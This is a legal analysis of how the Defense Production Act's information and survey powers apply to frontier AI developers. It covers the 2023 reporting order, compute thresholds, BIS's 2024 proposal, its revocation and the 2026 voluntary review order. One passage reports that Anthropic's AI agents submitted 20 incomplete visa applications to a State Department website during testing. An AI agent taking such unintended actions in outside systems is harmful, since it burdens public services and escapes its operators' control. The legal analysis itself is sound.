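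Before starting an inquiry under Section 705, officials must also define its scope and purpose and make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. A developer can usually keep its original records on its own premises if it supplies copies it certifies under oath. A person who receives a subpoena may bring a lawyer and make a record of the testimony.

Developers care a great deal about confidentiality because their answers could reveal how they train a model to a rival, or where the weights are to a thief. Section 705(d) bars officials from publishing or disclosing information that the president deems confidential, or for which the company has requested confidential treatment, unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to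 a year in prison, or both.

The clause doesn't specify whether passing a developer's answers to another agency counts as disclosure. From 1953 to 1992, a separate paragraph protected the files of the Korean War price control office from disclosure "either to the public or to another Federal agency". A government lawyer could argue that Congress knew how to forbid sharing between agencies but didn't do so in the remaining clause. A developer could reply that the old paragraph treated giving files to another agency as disclosure, so the word should still cover it. The government's reading fits existing practice better, since Commerce often conducts surveys at the request of the Pentagon and other departments.

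### Commerce's survey rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the priorities system, also conducts these surveys, under rules that date from 2015 (15 C.F.R. part 702). The surveys collect detailed information on the "health and competitiveness" of U.S. industry, according to govinfo.

The text posted by BIS requires a company that receives a survey to answer it completely by the deadline in the accompanying letter. Totals are not enough if the question asks for details. For example, if BIS asked how many chips a developer had in each data center, giving only a national total would count as a failure to comply.

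BIS treats every survey response as confidential, whether or not the company asks. The Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS, holds the president's power to release the information. Neither section 705(d) nor part 702 requires the under secretary to hear the company's objections before releasing it.

BIS can choose to exempt a company that has no physical presence in the United States, has no connection with the subject of the survey, closed more than 12 months ago or has been in business for less than a year. It can also excuse a company if answering would be impractical or take too much time. The exemption for young companies could matter in AI, where a well-funded startup can rent a large cluster within months of its founding.

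A private nondisclosure agreement doesn't excuse a developer from answering BIS. A developer that had promised a cloud provider to keep a cluster's location secret, for example, would still have to report it if asked. Requesting more time doesn't suspend the deadline, and extensions generally last no more than two weeks. If a company doesn't answer, BIS can issue a subpoena.

### Who had to report, and on what

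Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties under the Defense Production Act (Federal Register, 2023). Their stated aim was to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure.

One duty applied to companies that were developing, or had demonstrated an intent to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (weights). The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping people without expertise make biological weapons. Adding safeguards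 to such a model didn't take it outside the definition.

These companies had to report on three subjects, on an ongoing basis:

- **Training:** what the company was doing or planning to do to train and develop such models, and how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers.
- **Model weights:** who owned and possessed them, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them.
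- **Red-team results:** how the model performed when testers deliberately looked for dangerous or faulty behavior, and what the company had done to make it safer.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests of whether the model could replicate itself, influence real or virtual events, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, or help non-state actors develop or use biological weapons.

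Developers had to report the results of any of these tests they had conducted, but the order didn't require them to run the tests, so a developer that tested less had less to disclose. Developers also didn't have to hand over their models' weights or get the government's approval before training or releasing a model.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster, including individuals, also had to report its existence, location and computing power. A cloud company would therefore have had to report a large enough cluster even if it never trained a model. It is less clear whether a developer renting the whole cluster had to report it, because the developer could argue that it used the chips but didn't possess them.

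Under Section 4.2, Commerce also had to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models. Biden based that part on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so it isn't evidence of what the Defense Production Act can compel.

### The thresholds in chips and days

Commerce was supposed to define which models and clusters were large enough to report. In the meantime, the order set its own thresholds, measured in operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication:

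- **Most models:** more than 10^26 operations in training.
- **Models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA:** more than 10^23 operations in training.
- **Clusters:** a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, from machines in one data center with network links of over 100 gigabits a second.

Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly what a leading AI chip could do in 2023. A cluster needs 100,000 of them to reach the threshold:

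100,000 × 10^15 = 10^20 operations a second

Chips don't run at full speed during training, partly because they spend time waiting for data from one another. At 40 percent utilization, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second. The time it needs to reach the model threshold is:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The cluster threshold is based on theoretical maximum speed, so an owner can't avoid reporting by running the chips slowly. The model threshold counts the total computing used in training, however long it takes. A developer with 20,000 of these chips would pass 10^26 operations after about 145 days, and would have to report the model but not the cluster.

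The biological threshold is a thousand times lower. At the same utilization, 1,000 chips would reach it in just under three days. It could therefore apply to biotechnology companies and university laboratories with far less compute than a frontier AI developer.

Computing power is a practical trigger for reporting because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But it is an imperfect measure of danger. A video generator could exceed the threshold while posing little security risk, and a model that could help hackers might go unreported because it was trained more efficiently.

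In September 2024, BIS thought that all or virtually all models in use fell below the threshold, citing research by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI development. Models soon passed it. Epoch AI has since estimated that xAI used several times 10^26 operations to train Grok 3 and Grok 4, both released in 2025.

### The January 2024 survey

Part 702 already allowed Commerce to send mandatory surveys, so it could start collecting information without a new regulation. On January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, BIS sent such a survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. Bullock describes it as a one-off survey that collected information similar to what BIS later proposed to gather regularly.

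A single survey couldn't fully carry out an order for ongoing reports. It reached only the companies that BIS had identified, and it recorded their plans at one point in time. If a developer decided in March to double the size of its next training run, its January answers would be out of date.

### Quarterly notices under the September 2024 proposal

BIS proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, 2024. The proposal would have added section 702.7 to the survey rules and required companies to report to BIS without waiting for a survey.

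BIS justified the proposal by citing the needs of the defense industry. Manufacturers were already using AI in aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software, and the agency expected dual-use foundation models to improve these products. The government therefore needed to know how many U.S. companies could build such models, and whether it should stimulate their development. It also wanted the safety results, because a model that behaves unpredictably could cause accidents in military equipment. In its announcement, BIS also cited the risk that foreign adversaries and non-state actors could misuse the models.

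The process would have worked as follows:

1. **Notice.** A company emails BIS by April 15, July 15, October 15 or January 15 if it is carrying out a training run or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or plans to do so within six months.
2. **Questions.** BIS sends detailed questions, and the company has 30 calendar days to answer all of them.
3. **Corrections.** If BIS finds a notice or an answer incomplete, the company has 14 days to submit a revised version. BIS can repeat this step until the response is complete.
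4. **Clarifications.** The company has seven days to answer any follow-up questions, though it can request more time.
5. **Quiet periods.** If the company has nothing new to report, it must confirm this each quarter. After seven such confirmations in a row, it can stop until it has something to report.

Suppose a developer plans to start a large training run on September 1. Its April 15 notice must include the run, because it covers plans up to October 15. If BIS sends its questions on May 1, the answers are due by May 31, which leaves the government three months to study them or ask for more before training begins.

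The system would have worked less well for sudden decisions. If the developer had first planned the run on April 20, it would not have had to report it until July 15. With the 100,000-chip cluster described above, it could have started training on April 20 and passed 10^26 operations in the third week of May.

BIS's proposed questions had to cover the three subjects in the executive order and a fourth, "other information" about safety, reliability or risks to national security. BIS presented the fourth as part of the order's mandate, but section 4.2 contains only the first three. BIS also left itself free to ask about anything else, because its questions "may not be limited to" the listed subjects. Bullock calls the resulting power to gather information "extremely broad and flexible".

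The reporting duty would have applied to U.S. citizens and permanent residents, individuals located in the country, and organizations formed under U.S. law, including their foreign branches, so a U.S. developer couldn't have avoided it by training at a branch in Norway. It would have covered universities and nonprofits as well as businesses.

### How BIS changed the thresholds

BIS kept the main numbers but changed several details:

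| | Executive order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Most models | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations in a training run |
| Models trained mainly on biological data | Over 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's theoretical maximum | 10^20 operations a second | Over 10^20 operations a second, "without sparsity" |
| Network links in the cluster | Over 100 gigabits a second | Over 300 gigabits a second |
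| Location of the cluster | One data center | No such limit |

Sparsity is a shortcut in which a chip skips some calculations that involve zeros. Counting it doubles the advertised speed of some chips. If the order's threshold included sparsity, 50,000 of the chips in the earlier example might be enough to reach the threshold. The proposal settled this by excluding sparsity, so the owner would need more than 100,000 chips.

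The faster network requirement would have narrowed the definition of a cluster, excluding some clusters with older or cheaper equipment. Dropping the single-location limit could have widened it to include chips that a developer split between neighboring data centers and connected with fast links.

The switch from counting a model's training to counting a "training run" made it unclear whether fine-tuning was a separate run. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune it. The total, 1.1 × 10^26, exceeds the executive order's threshold. But the proposal defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns", so the developer could argue that it had carried out two runs, each below the threshold. BIS could reply that the definition of training includes fine-tuning, so both stages belong to one run.

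BIS also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, which follows the industry's convention. AI training consists largely of such steps, so a developer that counted each one as a single operation would report about half the true total.

### Expected respondents, costs and comments

When BIS published the proposal, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It expected the number to grow as AI advanced, but thought future changes to the thresholds might limit the increase.

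It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies shared this equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or roughly two weeks of one person's time per quarter. With five companies, each would spend 1,000 hours. Even that is a small burden for a company that can afford a cluster of 100,000 chips, though meeting the short deadlines could take senior engineers away from other work.

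Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the government can't penalize anyone for ignoring a federal information request that lacks a valid control number from the White House budget office. BIS planned to use the number it already had for its industry surveys, which was quick but not a perfect fit. Those surveys are usually occasional, and a 2025 Commerce notice in the Federal Register still lists their frequency as "On Occasion".

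BIS asked for comments by October 11, 2024, particularly on the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how it should collect and store such sensitive information. According to Bullock, none of the leading AI developers that responded opposed mandatory reporting in principle:

- **Anthropic** wanted reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer questions, changes to some definitions, and secure handling of the answers.
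- **OpenAI** wanted BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security. It also asked BIS to use the information solely for the purpose stated in the executive order.

OpenAI's request would have narrowed the proposal more than Anthropic's, which mostly concerned the timetable and security. OpenAI wanted to limit the purposes for which the government could use developers' answers, which could have stopped it from using them to prepare a rated order for a developer's model or an allocation of its chips. Section 705(d) restricts who may see the information, but not how officials inside the government use it.

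*Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, a comment from the think tank IAPS, recommended a voluntary reporting channel for individual employees and third parties, which could have brought in information that companies left out of their answers. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, objected to using the Act to require reports from AI developers at all.

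### After the revocation

In October 2024, Bullock expected BIS to adopt an amended version soon, unless the next administration changed course. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, before BIS had adopted anything. He did so through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The revocation ended the president's instruction to Commerce but didn't change section 705 or the survey rules in part 702. BIS could still have adopted a reporting rule under its general authority, although it would have had to rewrite its proposal, which relied on the revoked order throughout.

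Commerce's spring 2025 agenda still included the proposal. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) lists it under "Final Rule Stage." This is weak evidence that the Trump administration meant to adopt it, because the publication marks new items with an asterisk and this one has none, so it had probably carried over from an earlier agenda.

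As of July 20, 2026, 18 months after the executive order was revoked, BIS had not put the proposed rule into force. On that date, part 702 in the eCFR's *Title 15* ended at section 702.6, without the proposed section 702.7. Because a proposed rule isn't binding, developers never had to send the quarterly notices.

It is unclear what Commerce has done with the answers to the January 2024 survey. The confidentiality clause still protects them, because it covers information "obtained under this section" and has no time limit. But section 705 doesn't require the government to return or destroy information when an inquiry ends, so a developer that wanted its answers deleted would need to rely on another law.

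Developers' answers to the earlier survey might slightly restrict a new one, since BIS may not ask for data that duplicates what it already has. A developer could use this rule to resist a question about who owned an older model's weights in 2024. It would have little success resisting questions about its current training plans, which its earlier answers couldn't have covered.

The Trump administration has since set up a voluntary alternative. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, it asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine certain models before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as critical infrastructure companies. The order covers models based on their cyber capabilities, as assessed by a classified testing process, rather than their training compute. Using capabilities avoids some of the problems with the 10^26 threshold, and early access would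 let officials examine models themselves instead of relying on developers' accounts. But the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major companies decline to take part.

Commerce could still send those companies a mandatory survey under part 702, as it did in January 2024.

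## How far the reporting power reaches

Commerce has already required AI developers to answer one survey. Officials worried about a new model might also want its developer to run new tests, give them access to the model, or delay its release. The developer can resist by arguing that the demand isn't for information, or that the information is unrelated to enforcing or administering the Act.

### What an ordinary survey looks like

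On November 16, 2026, the government began sending a section 705 survey on additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, to about 500 companies. The Pentagon wants to use printed parts for repairs and to replace components that are hard to find. Before it can rely on them, it has to approve the raw material, the machine's calibration, the software and the shape of the part, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026). Approval can take years and is hardest on small suppliers and newcomers.

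The survey covers capital spending, machine use, supplies of powder and other raw materials, and software. Officials plan to use the answers to set common standards for the armed services, steer investment and write a joint strategy. A guide attached to BIS's rules lists other common topics, including customers, suppliers, employment, finances and research.

The 2023 order's AI reports were to continue indefinitely, and they covered dangerous behavior as well as industrial capacity. They also came from far fewer companies, which makes confidentiality harder to protect. BIS tells companies that it will publish their answers only in aggregated form. That hides each company well among 500 respondents, but if only four developers had trained a model above the threshold, each could learn a good deal about the other three from a published average.

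The Pentagon's inquiry into printed parts and the AI reporting required by Biden's order are both partly about whether the military can trust a product. A defender of AI reporting could say that red-team results help show whether a model can be trusted, as material tests do for a printed part. A critic would answer that the Pentagon is trying to speed up purchases of parts it wants, while Biden's order covered large models whether or not any agency wanted to buy them.

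### The dispute over purpose

Critics said Biden's order used a survey power to regulate safety. LawAI reports that Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbying groups questioned the order's legality. They argued, among other things, that the Act is meant for producing things, not restricting them, and that AI wasn't a national emergency.

The critics have some historical support. Past surveys usually described an industry at one point in time and ended in a written assessment, whereas BIS wanted a continuous supply of information for making AI policy. After signing a renewal of the Act in 1992, George H.W. Bush objected even to ordinary surveys, saying that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives" of business owners and workers. Congress expressly approved studies of that kind in 2003, so his remark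 is a weak guide to the law today.

The defenders first point to the text of Section 705, which doesn't require an emergency. Bullock argues that nothing in the Act rules out continuous surveys or limits the Act to increasing defense production. He cites Baker, who expected AI surveys to meet "challenge and controversy" but considered the authority for them strong.

Past practice also supports the defenders. BIS has completed more than 60 surveys since 1986, and *Industrial Base Assessments*, an archived list of government studies, includes studies of clothing, biotechnology and assistive technology. Some of those studies may not have relied on compulsory surveys, but they show that officials have long looked beyond weapons makers.

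Bullock also points out that presidents have used the Act to supply California with natural gas and to block Chinese investment in U.S. chip companies. These examples are less useful for judging the reach of the reporting power because they relied on other sections of the Act.

The text partly supports each side. Congress wrote that the reporting power "includes" industry studies, so the power isn't limited to them. But the information must help officials enforce or administer the Act, which is a stricter requirement than having some link to national defense. Officials administer the Act by doing what it authorizes, such as placing rated orders, allocating supplies and financing production. A model's error rate bears on whether the Pentagon should order it, but a fact useful only for deciding whether the public should have the model doesn't obviously bear on any of these decisions.

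The government could argue that the allocation power lets it stop a dangerous training run, so it needs to know which runs are dangerous. That argument would make the reporting duty depend on one of the most doubtful uses of the allocation power.

Commerce's rules are narrower than the Act. They define a survey as a request for information that supports both an assessment of an industry or technology and a corresponding study. The words "or technology" would let BIS study frontier models themselves. To monitor developers without producing a study, BIS would have to change the definition or write a separate rule, as it tried to do in 2024.

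### Existing test results and safety practices

The government's case is strongest when it asks for test results the developer already has, because these are records and can help officials decide whether to order a model, pay for improvements or look for another supplier. A developer with no defense contracts would have to answer too, since BIS's grounds for exemption don't include a lack of defense business.

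A developer might have a better objection under the rule against duplicate requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce, reviews some models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. If CAISI already had adequate results from a model's hacking tests, the developer could tell BIS to get them from CAISI. It couldn't use this objection to withhold results CAISI had never seen.

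Questions about safety practice are harder to justify when they have no link to defense supply. Suppose BIS asked what a developer's chatbot does when a teenager mentions self-harm. The answer matters for safety, but it is hard to see which decision under the Act would depend on it.

BIS would have a stronger case for asking how the developer stops people from using its model to attack water systems. Under the broad reading, BIS could ask this because protecting critical infrastructure is part of national defense. Under the narrow reading, BIS would have to identify an industry study for which it needed the answer. It could probably do that, for example with a study of whether U.S. companies can supply secure models to utilities.

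That example also supports the critics' complaint that a skilled official can attach a defense purpose to almost any safety question. The Act lets the president decide what is necessary or appropriate, so a judge would probably reject only the questions with the weakest connection to defense.

### Tests the developer hasn't run

The 2023 order didn't require developers to run new tests. A stricter president might want every developer to test whether its model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus.

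The government could argue that answering a survey often takes work. A company may have to add up figures for the first time, and BIS's surveys also ask for forecasts, which may not exist until the company makes them. In this view, running a test is just a more laborious way to produce an answer.

The developer would reply that section 705 lets officials obtain information and require reports, not commission research. Suppose a reliable answer required 200 volunteers to attempt laboratory tasks for two months, half of them with the model's help. Hardly anyone would call that experiment a survey response, so "We haven't tested this" would probably be a complete answer.

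The developer has the better argument for anything beyond a quick check. The government could instead try to buy the tests with a rated order, since "services" is a broad term. But a developer that has never sold such tests could reject the order on the ground that it doesn't perform that service, and Commerce would have to override the rejection.

### Inspecting the model or testing it

Under the inspection power in section 705, an official could visit a data center to check where the model weights are and who has access to them.

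It is less clear whether an inspector could run the model. A government lawyer could argue that a model is the company's property, and that inspecting a machine can include switching it on. A developer would argue that inspecting means examining what is already there, and that giving a model thousands of prompts to see how it behaves is an experiment.

In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) conclude that forcing a company to disclose a model to the government doesn't fit neatly into any of the Act's powers. They call Title VII a "potpourri" of provisions that mainly help officials administer the Act, and they think its information power is for finding weak points in supply chains. They accept that this power includes inspecting a company's property but don't explain why a model wouldn't count as property. Their argument about purpose is stronger. If officials are testing a model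 only to decide whether it is safe to release, the test has little to do with supply.

Much would depend on how officials carried out the test. If they spent two days watching the developer's engineers run the model in its own offices, the visit would resemble a factory inspection. If they demanded a copy of the weights to test elsewhere, they would be taking property. A month of remote access would fall between the two. It would use the developer's compute and might require the developer's staff to switch off safeguards, so the developer could argue that the government was demanding a free service and calling it an inspection.

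Commerce's survey rules mention the power to inspect, but they set out procedures only for surveys and other requests for information, not for testing models. BIS would have a much stronger case if it first adopted a rule stating who could test a model, for how long and for what purpose.

### Notice and delay before release

A planned release date is ordinary business information. BIS already asks companies for forecasts, and its 2024 proposal would have required notice of large training runs up to six months ahead. Officials could say they needed the date to plan purchases or to prepare power companies for new kinds of cyberattack. A developer could dispute those purposes, but it couldn't plausibly deny that the date is information.

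Holding back a release is different. Nothing in section 705 lets officials keep a product off the market until they like what they learn.

Officials might try to delay a release indirectly by requiring complete answers at least 30 days beforehand. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on June 1 and answers on May 2. On May 30, BIS decides that one answer is incomplete and gives the developer 14 days to correct it. If the developer submits the correction on June 13 and the 30 days start again, it can't release the model until July 13.

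One correction has therefore delayed the developer by six weeks. If BIS could keep sending the answers back, the reporting duty would work like a license. The 2024 proposal allowed repeated corrections but didn't require developers to delay a release until they were made. LawAI, which takes a fairly broad view of section 705, thinks a comprehensive licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation.

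### Compelled disclosure and the First Amendment

A developer could challenge a reporting duty under the First Amendment even if section 705 authorized the questions, because the amendment can protect a company from being forced to speak as well as from censorship.

The free speech objection is weak when the government wants plain facts. Companies routinely report their income, workplace injuries and pollution to agencies, and courts seldom treat these duties as a free speech problem. The number of chips in a cluster, who owns the weights and how a model scored on a test are facts of the same kind.

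The objection is stronger when a company has to give its opinion on a disputed subject. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a state law probably violated the First Amendment by making online businesses assess how their services might harm children and give those assessments to the state on request. The court reached this conclusion even though the state had to keep the assessments confidential, so BIS's promise of confidentiality might not be enough to defeat a developer's claim.

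Red-team reports can contain both facts and opinions. A developer can answer "What share of requests for nerve agent recipes did the model refuse?" with a fact, but answering "Could the model have a harmful influence on public debate?" requires an opinion on a subject close to the one in the California case. The government would argue that national security gives it a stronger reason to ask, but it could avoid much of the dispute by asking only for measurable results. A developer that won on this ground would probably still have to report, but could leave particular questions unanswered.

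### The 2026 debate over mandatory vetting

In spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find and exploit software flaws, the White House considered having the government review powerful models before release. An early draft of an executive order would have made that review mandatory, according to reports cited in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

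Ball and Frazier warned in early May that the Act was an unlikely basis for such a system, and proposed a voluntary test period instead. Six days later, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the government to award contracts only to developers that passed a review, CNA reports. The group also wanted Congress to create an office that would enforce mandatory requirements. The government wouldn't need the Act to set conditions for its own purchases, but a developer that didn't want government contracts could ignore those conditions.

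Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, made the review voluntary. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), relies on "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" and names no statute that authorizes the review, whereas the 2023 order named the Defense Production Act. Under section 3(c) of the 2026 order, nothing in its provisions on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

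A commentator in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* argues that the government chose a voluntary review because it had no statutory authority for a mandatory one. That fits Ball and Frazier's analysis, but the reason stated in the order is the policy goal of avoiding "overly burdensome regulation". The choice therefore doesn't prove that the administration's lawyers thought the Act was too weak.

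The framework that agencies drew up under the order might settle the question, but the government has kept it secret. De Mooy (2026) wrote in August, in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, that the process appeared to have no legal basis beyond government pressure. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the framework was still not public on October 13. Outsiders therefore can't check whether it relies on the Act.

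Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and the company disabled access to the most powerful version. The Center for American Progress argues that this and other steps amount to a de facto licensing system. Developers may experience it that way, but Commerce acted under export law, so the episode isn't evidence that section 705 lets the government hold back a model.

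A developer might have clearer legal protection for sensitive test results if BIS required them in a compulsory survey than if the developer shared them voluntarily under the June order. The confidentiality clause in section 705 wouldn't automatically cover what a developer shares under the order, which calls for confidentiality and nondisclosure terms but leaves the details to the secret framework.

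### Whether a president could restore AI reporting

While section 705 remains in force, a president could restore much of the 2023 reporting system without a new statute. The quickest way would be another one-off survey like the one in January 2024. The additive manufacturing survey shows that the Trump administration is willing to use this power. BIS would need to tie a new AI survey to the industry's ability to support national defense and leave out anything it could already get from CAISI.

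Commerce would need a new rule to require regular reports. The June order wouldn't prevent one. Section 3(c) of the order concerns licenses and preclearance, not reports, and limits only what that part of the order authorizes. Another clause preserves the powers agencies already have by law.

BIS would also be the natural office to send the questions. The National Security Agency decides which models the voluntary framework covers, but BIS said in a filing that many defense and other agencies lack the legal authority to make companies answer surveys.

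The administration is considering whether to require reports of AI incidents. On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy and gave it 120 days to report back. Its charter mentions a possible legal duty to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

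MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that the group's head, Jay Clayton, explained the idea with a case in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. Such a case would test the limits of section 705 because, although an incident report is information, unwanted visa applications have little to do with industrial capacity or critical infrastructure. The government would have to argue that the incident shows how reliable the agents would be in military use. It could much more easily defend a rule limited to incidents that affect defense systems, power grids or other critical infrastructure.

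## Refusing an order and challenging it in court

A developer that thinks an order goes beyond the Act still has to respond by a deadline. It has five choices:

| Choice | Time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 working days to answer a DO order, 10 for a DX order | Lost capacity for customers or research |
| Reject on a listed ground | The same deadlines, with none for Commerce's response | Commerce may override the rejection |
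| Ask Commerce for relief | 25 working days for an answer, longer with an appeal | The developer usually has to comply in the meantime |
| Comply under protest and sue | Days for emergency relief, months for a judgment | Legal fees, and performance unless a judge suspends the order |
| Refuse | None | Prosecution, an injunction and contempt fines |

The second choice isn't available against an allocation order.

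### Asking Commerce for relief

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Adjustments or exceptions* gives a company two grounds for relief from an order. The company can show that the order causes it "undue or exceptional hardship" that others in similar circumstances don't generally suffer, or that following the order would be contrary to the intent of the Act or the priorities regulation.

A developer that would have to cut off a hospital to fill the order could argue hardship. One with a legal objection would do better to argue that the order goes beyond what Congress intended, for example because Congress gave the government priority over other customers but not the power to remove usage restrictions. Either way, the developer would have to persuade the same part of the Commerce Department that runs the priorities system and may already have overridden its rejection of the order.

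Commerce has 25 working days to answer a request for relief from an order. A developer that loses has 45 days to appeal to an assistant secretary, who must give written reasons but only has to decide within "a reasonable time". Neither the request nor the appeal suspends the order unless Commerce agrees in writing. If the Pentagon ordered 90 days of model access and the developer asked for relief on the first day, more than a third of the period could pass before Commerce answered. These time limits come from the regulation as of February 2026. The eCFR records changes to part 700 that July, but the sections on relief and appeals remained.

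Commerce also offers individual exceptions from an August 2026 allocation order, which used the priorities regulation to restrict sales of tungsten scrap and black mass, a material recovered from shredded batteries. According to Steptoe's *BIS Issues Temporary Export Allocation Requirements for Black Mass and Tungsten Scrap* (2026), sellers must allocate their monthly sales to U.S. persons for a year unless BIS authorizes otherwise. If Commerce similarly restricted foreign access to AI models, a developer might get permission to keep serving a particular customer long before a court ruled on the whole order.

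### Penalties for refusing

Section 103 of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4513) makes it a crime to willfully disobey Title I or an order issued under it. The maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. Section 705 sets the same maximum for willfully refusing to provide information. Section 705's maximum fine was $1,000 until 1992, according to notes in the U.S. Code.

A court could fine a company more than the Act's $10,000 maximum, because a general sentencing law (18 U.S.C. 3571) allows fines of up to $200,000 for organizations convicted of this kind of misdemeanor. The limit is twice the financial gain or loss from the offense, if that is higher.

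A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every 16 seconds and $200,000 about every five minutes. Even 100 convictions at $200,000 each would cost it $20 million, or 0.1 percent of that revenue. Such fines would hardly deter it, but the possibility of prison might deter its executives.

Executives could face charges even if they never handled the order. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General provisions* forbids anyone to "solicit, influence or permit" another person's violation, which would cover a chief executive who told engineers to ignore an order.

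Prosecutors would have to prove that the violation was willful, which in most federal criminal law means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. A developer that misread a delivery date therefore hasn't committed a crime. But Commerce can write to a company about an inadvertent violation and tell it how to correct it. If the company doesn't, Commerce may treat the violation as willful.

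The law is less clear about a developer that refuses on its lawyers' advice. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), a tax case, the Supreme Court held that a sincere misunderstanding of a legal duty can defeat a charge of willfulness, but a belief that the law is unconstitutional can't. By that standard, a developer that honestly thought the regulation let it reject an order would have a better defense than one that refused because it thought the order violated the First Amendment. However, courts treat willfulness in tax cases as a special subject and might not apply the same distinction under the Defense Production Act.

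Refusing a Pentagon order could also violate the Selective Service Act, which gives the president a separate power to order goods for the armed forces. The maximum penalty is a $50,000 fine and three years in prison, according to *Violations, penalties, and remedies*, a parallel rule for health resources in the Code of Federal Regulations. The president can also take over the plant of a company that refuses such an order. But the Selective Service Act covers "articles or materials" and doesn't mention services, so it would fit a chipmaker much better than a developer that sells access to a model.

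### Injunctions and contempt

An official who wants the model would get more from an injunction, a court order making the developer comply. Section 706 (50 U.S.C. 4556), in the text published by govinfo, lets the president apply for one when he believes a company has violated the Act or is about to, so he doesn't have to wait for the developer to miss a delivery date. The Attorney General controls all litigation under the Act, so the Pentagon would need the Justice Department's support.

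If the president shows a violation, the court "shall" grant an injunction or another order, and the government doesn't have to post a bond. An injunction still isn't automatic, because the Supreme Court held in *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944) that judges could decline to issue one under nearly identical language in a wartime price control law. A judge might do so if the developer had already corrected the violation.

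The developer could also argue that it hasn't violated the Act, because the order exceeds the president's authority. Refusing is therefore one way to get a court to examine the order. But the developer would be a defendant, and prosecutors could charge its executives if it lost.

If a judge issues an injunction and the developer still refuses, the judge can hold the developer in contempt. The Act sets no maximum for contempt fines, and a judge can make them large enough to make even a rich company comply. At $5 million a day, they would reach $450 million after 90 days, or 45,000 times the $10,000 fine in section 103. A judge can also jail executives until the company obeys the injunction.

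The developer couldn't safely ignore the injunction while it appealed. In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the Supreme Court upheld the contempt convictions of a union and its president for defying a court order during a coal dispute. It said that people must obey such an order until a court overturns it, even if the order turns out to be wrong.

Courts can enforce demands for information in much the same way. If a developer ignores a subpoena under section 705, the government can ask a district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Commerce can also apply for an inspection warrant without notifying the developer. If officials have reason to expect a refusal, they can apply before asking to enter.

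### Complying under protest

Rozenshtein thought that if Anthropic had received a formal order in February 2026, it would most likely have complied under protest and immediately sought a temporary restraining order. Courts can sometimes grant one within days. It normally lasts up to 14 days, which gives the judge time to consider a preliminary injunction that would suspend the government's order until the case ends. If an emergency left a developer only six hours to answer a rated order, it would probably have to accept before it could get a hearing.

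A developer that chose this course would want to object in writing when it accepts. Otherwise the government could say the developer had entered the contract voluntarily. The government might also argue that a dispute over a signed contract belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money. The developer would answer that it is challenging the government's power to impose the contract at all.

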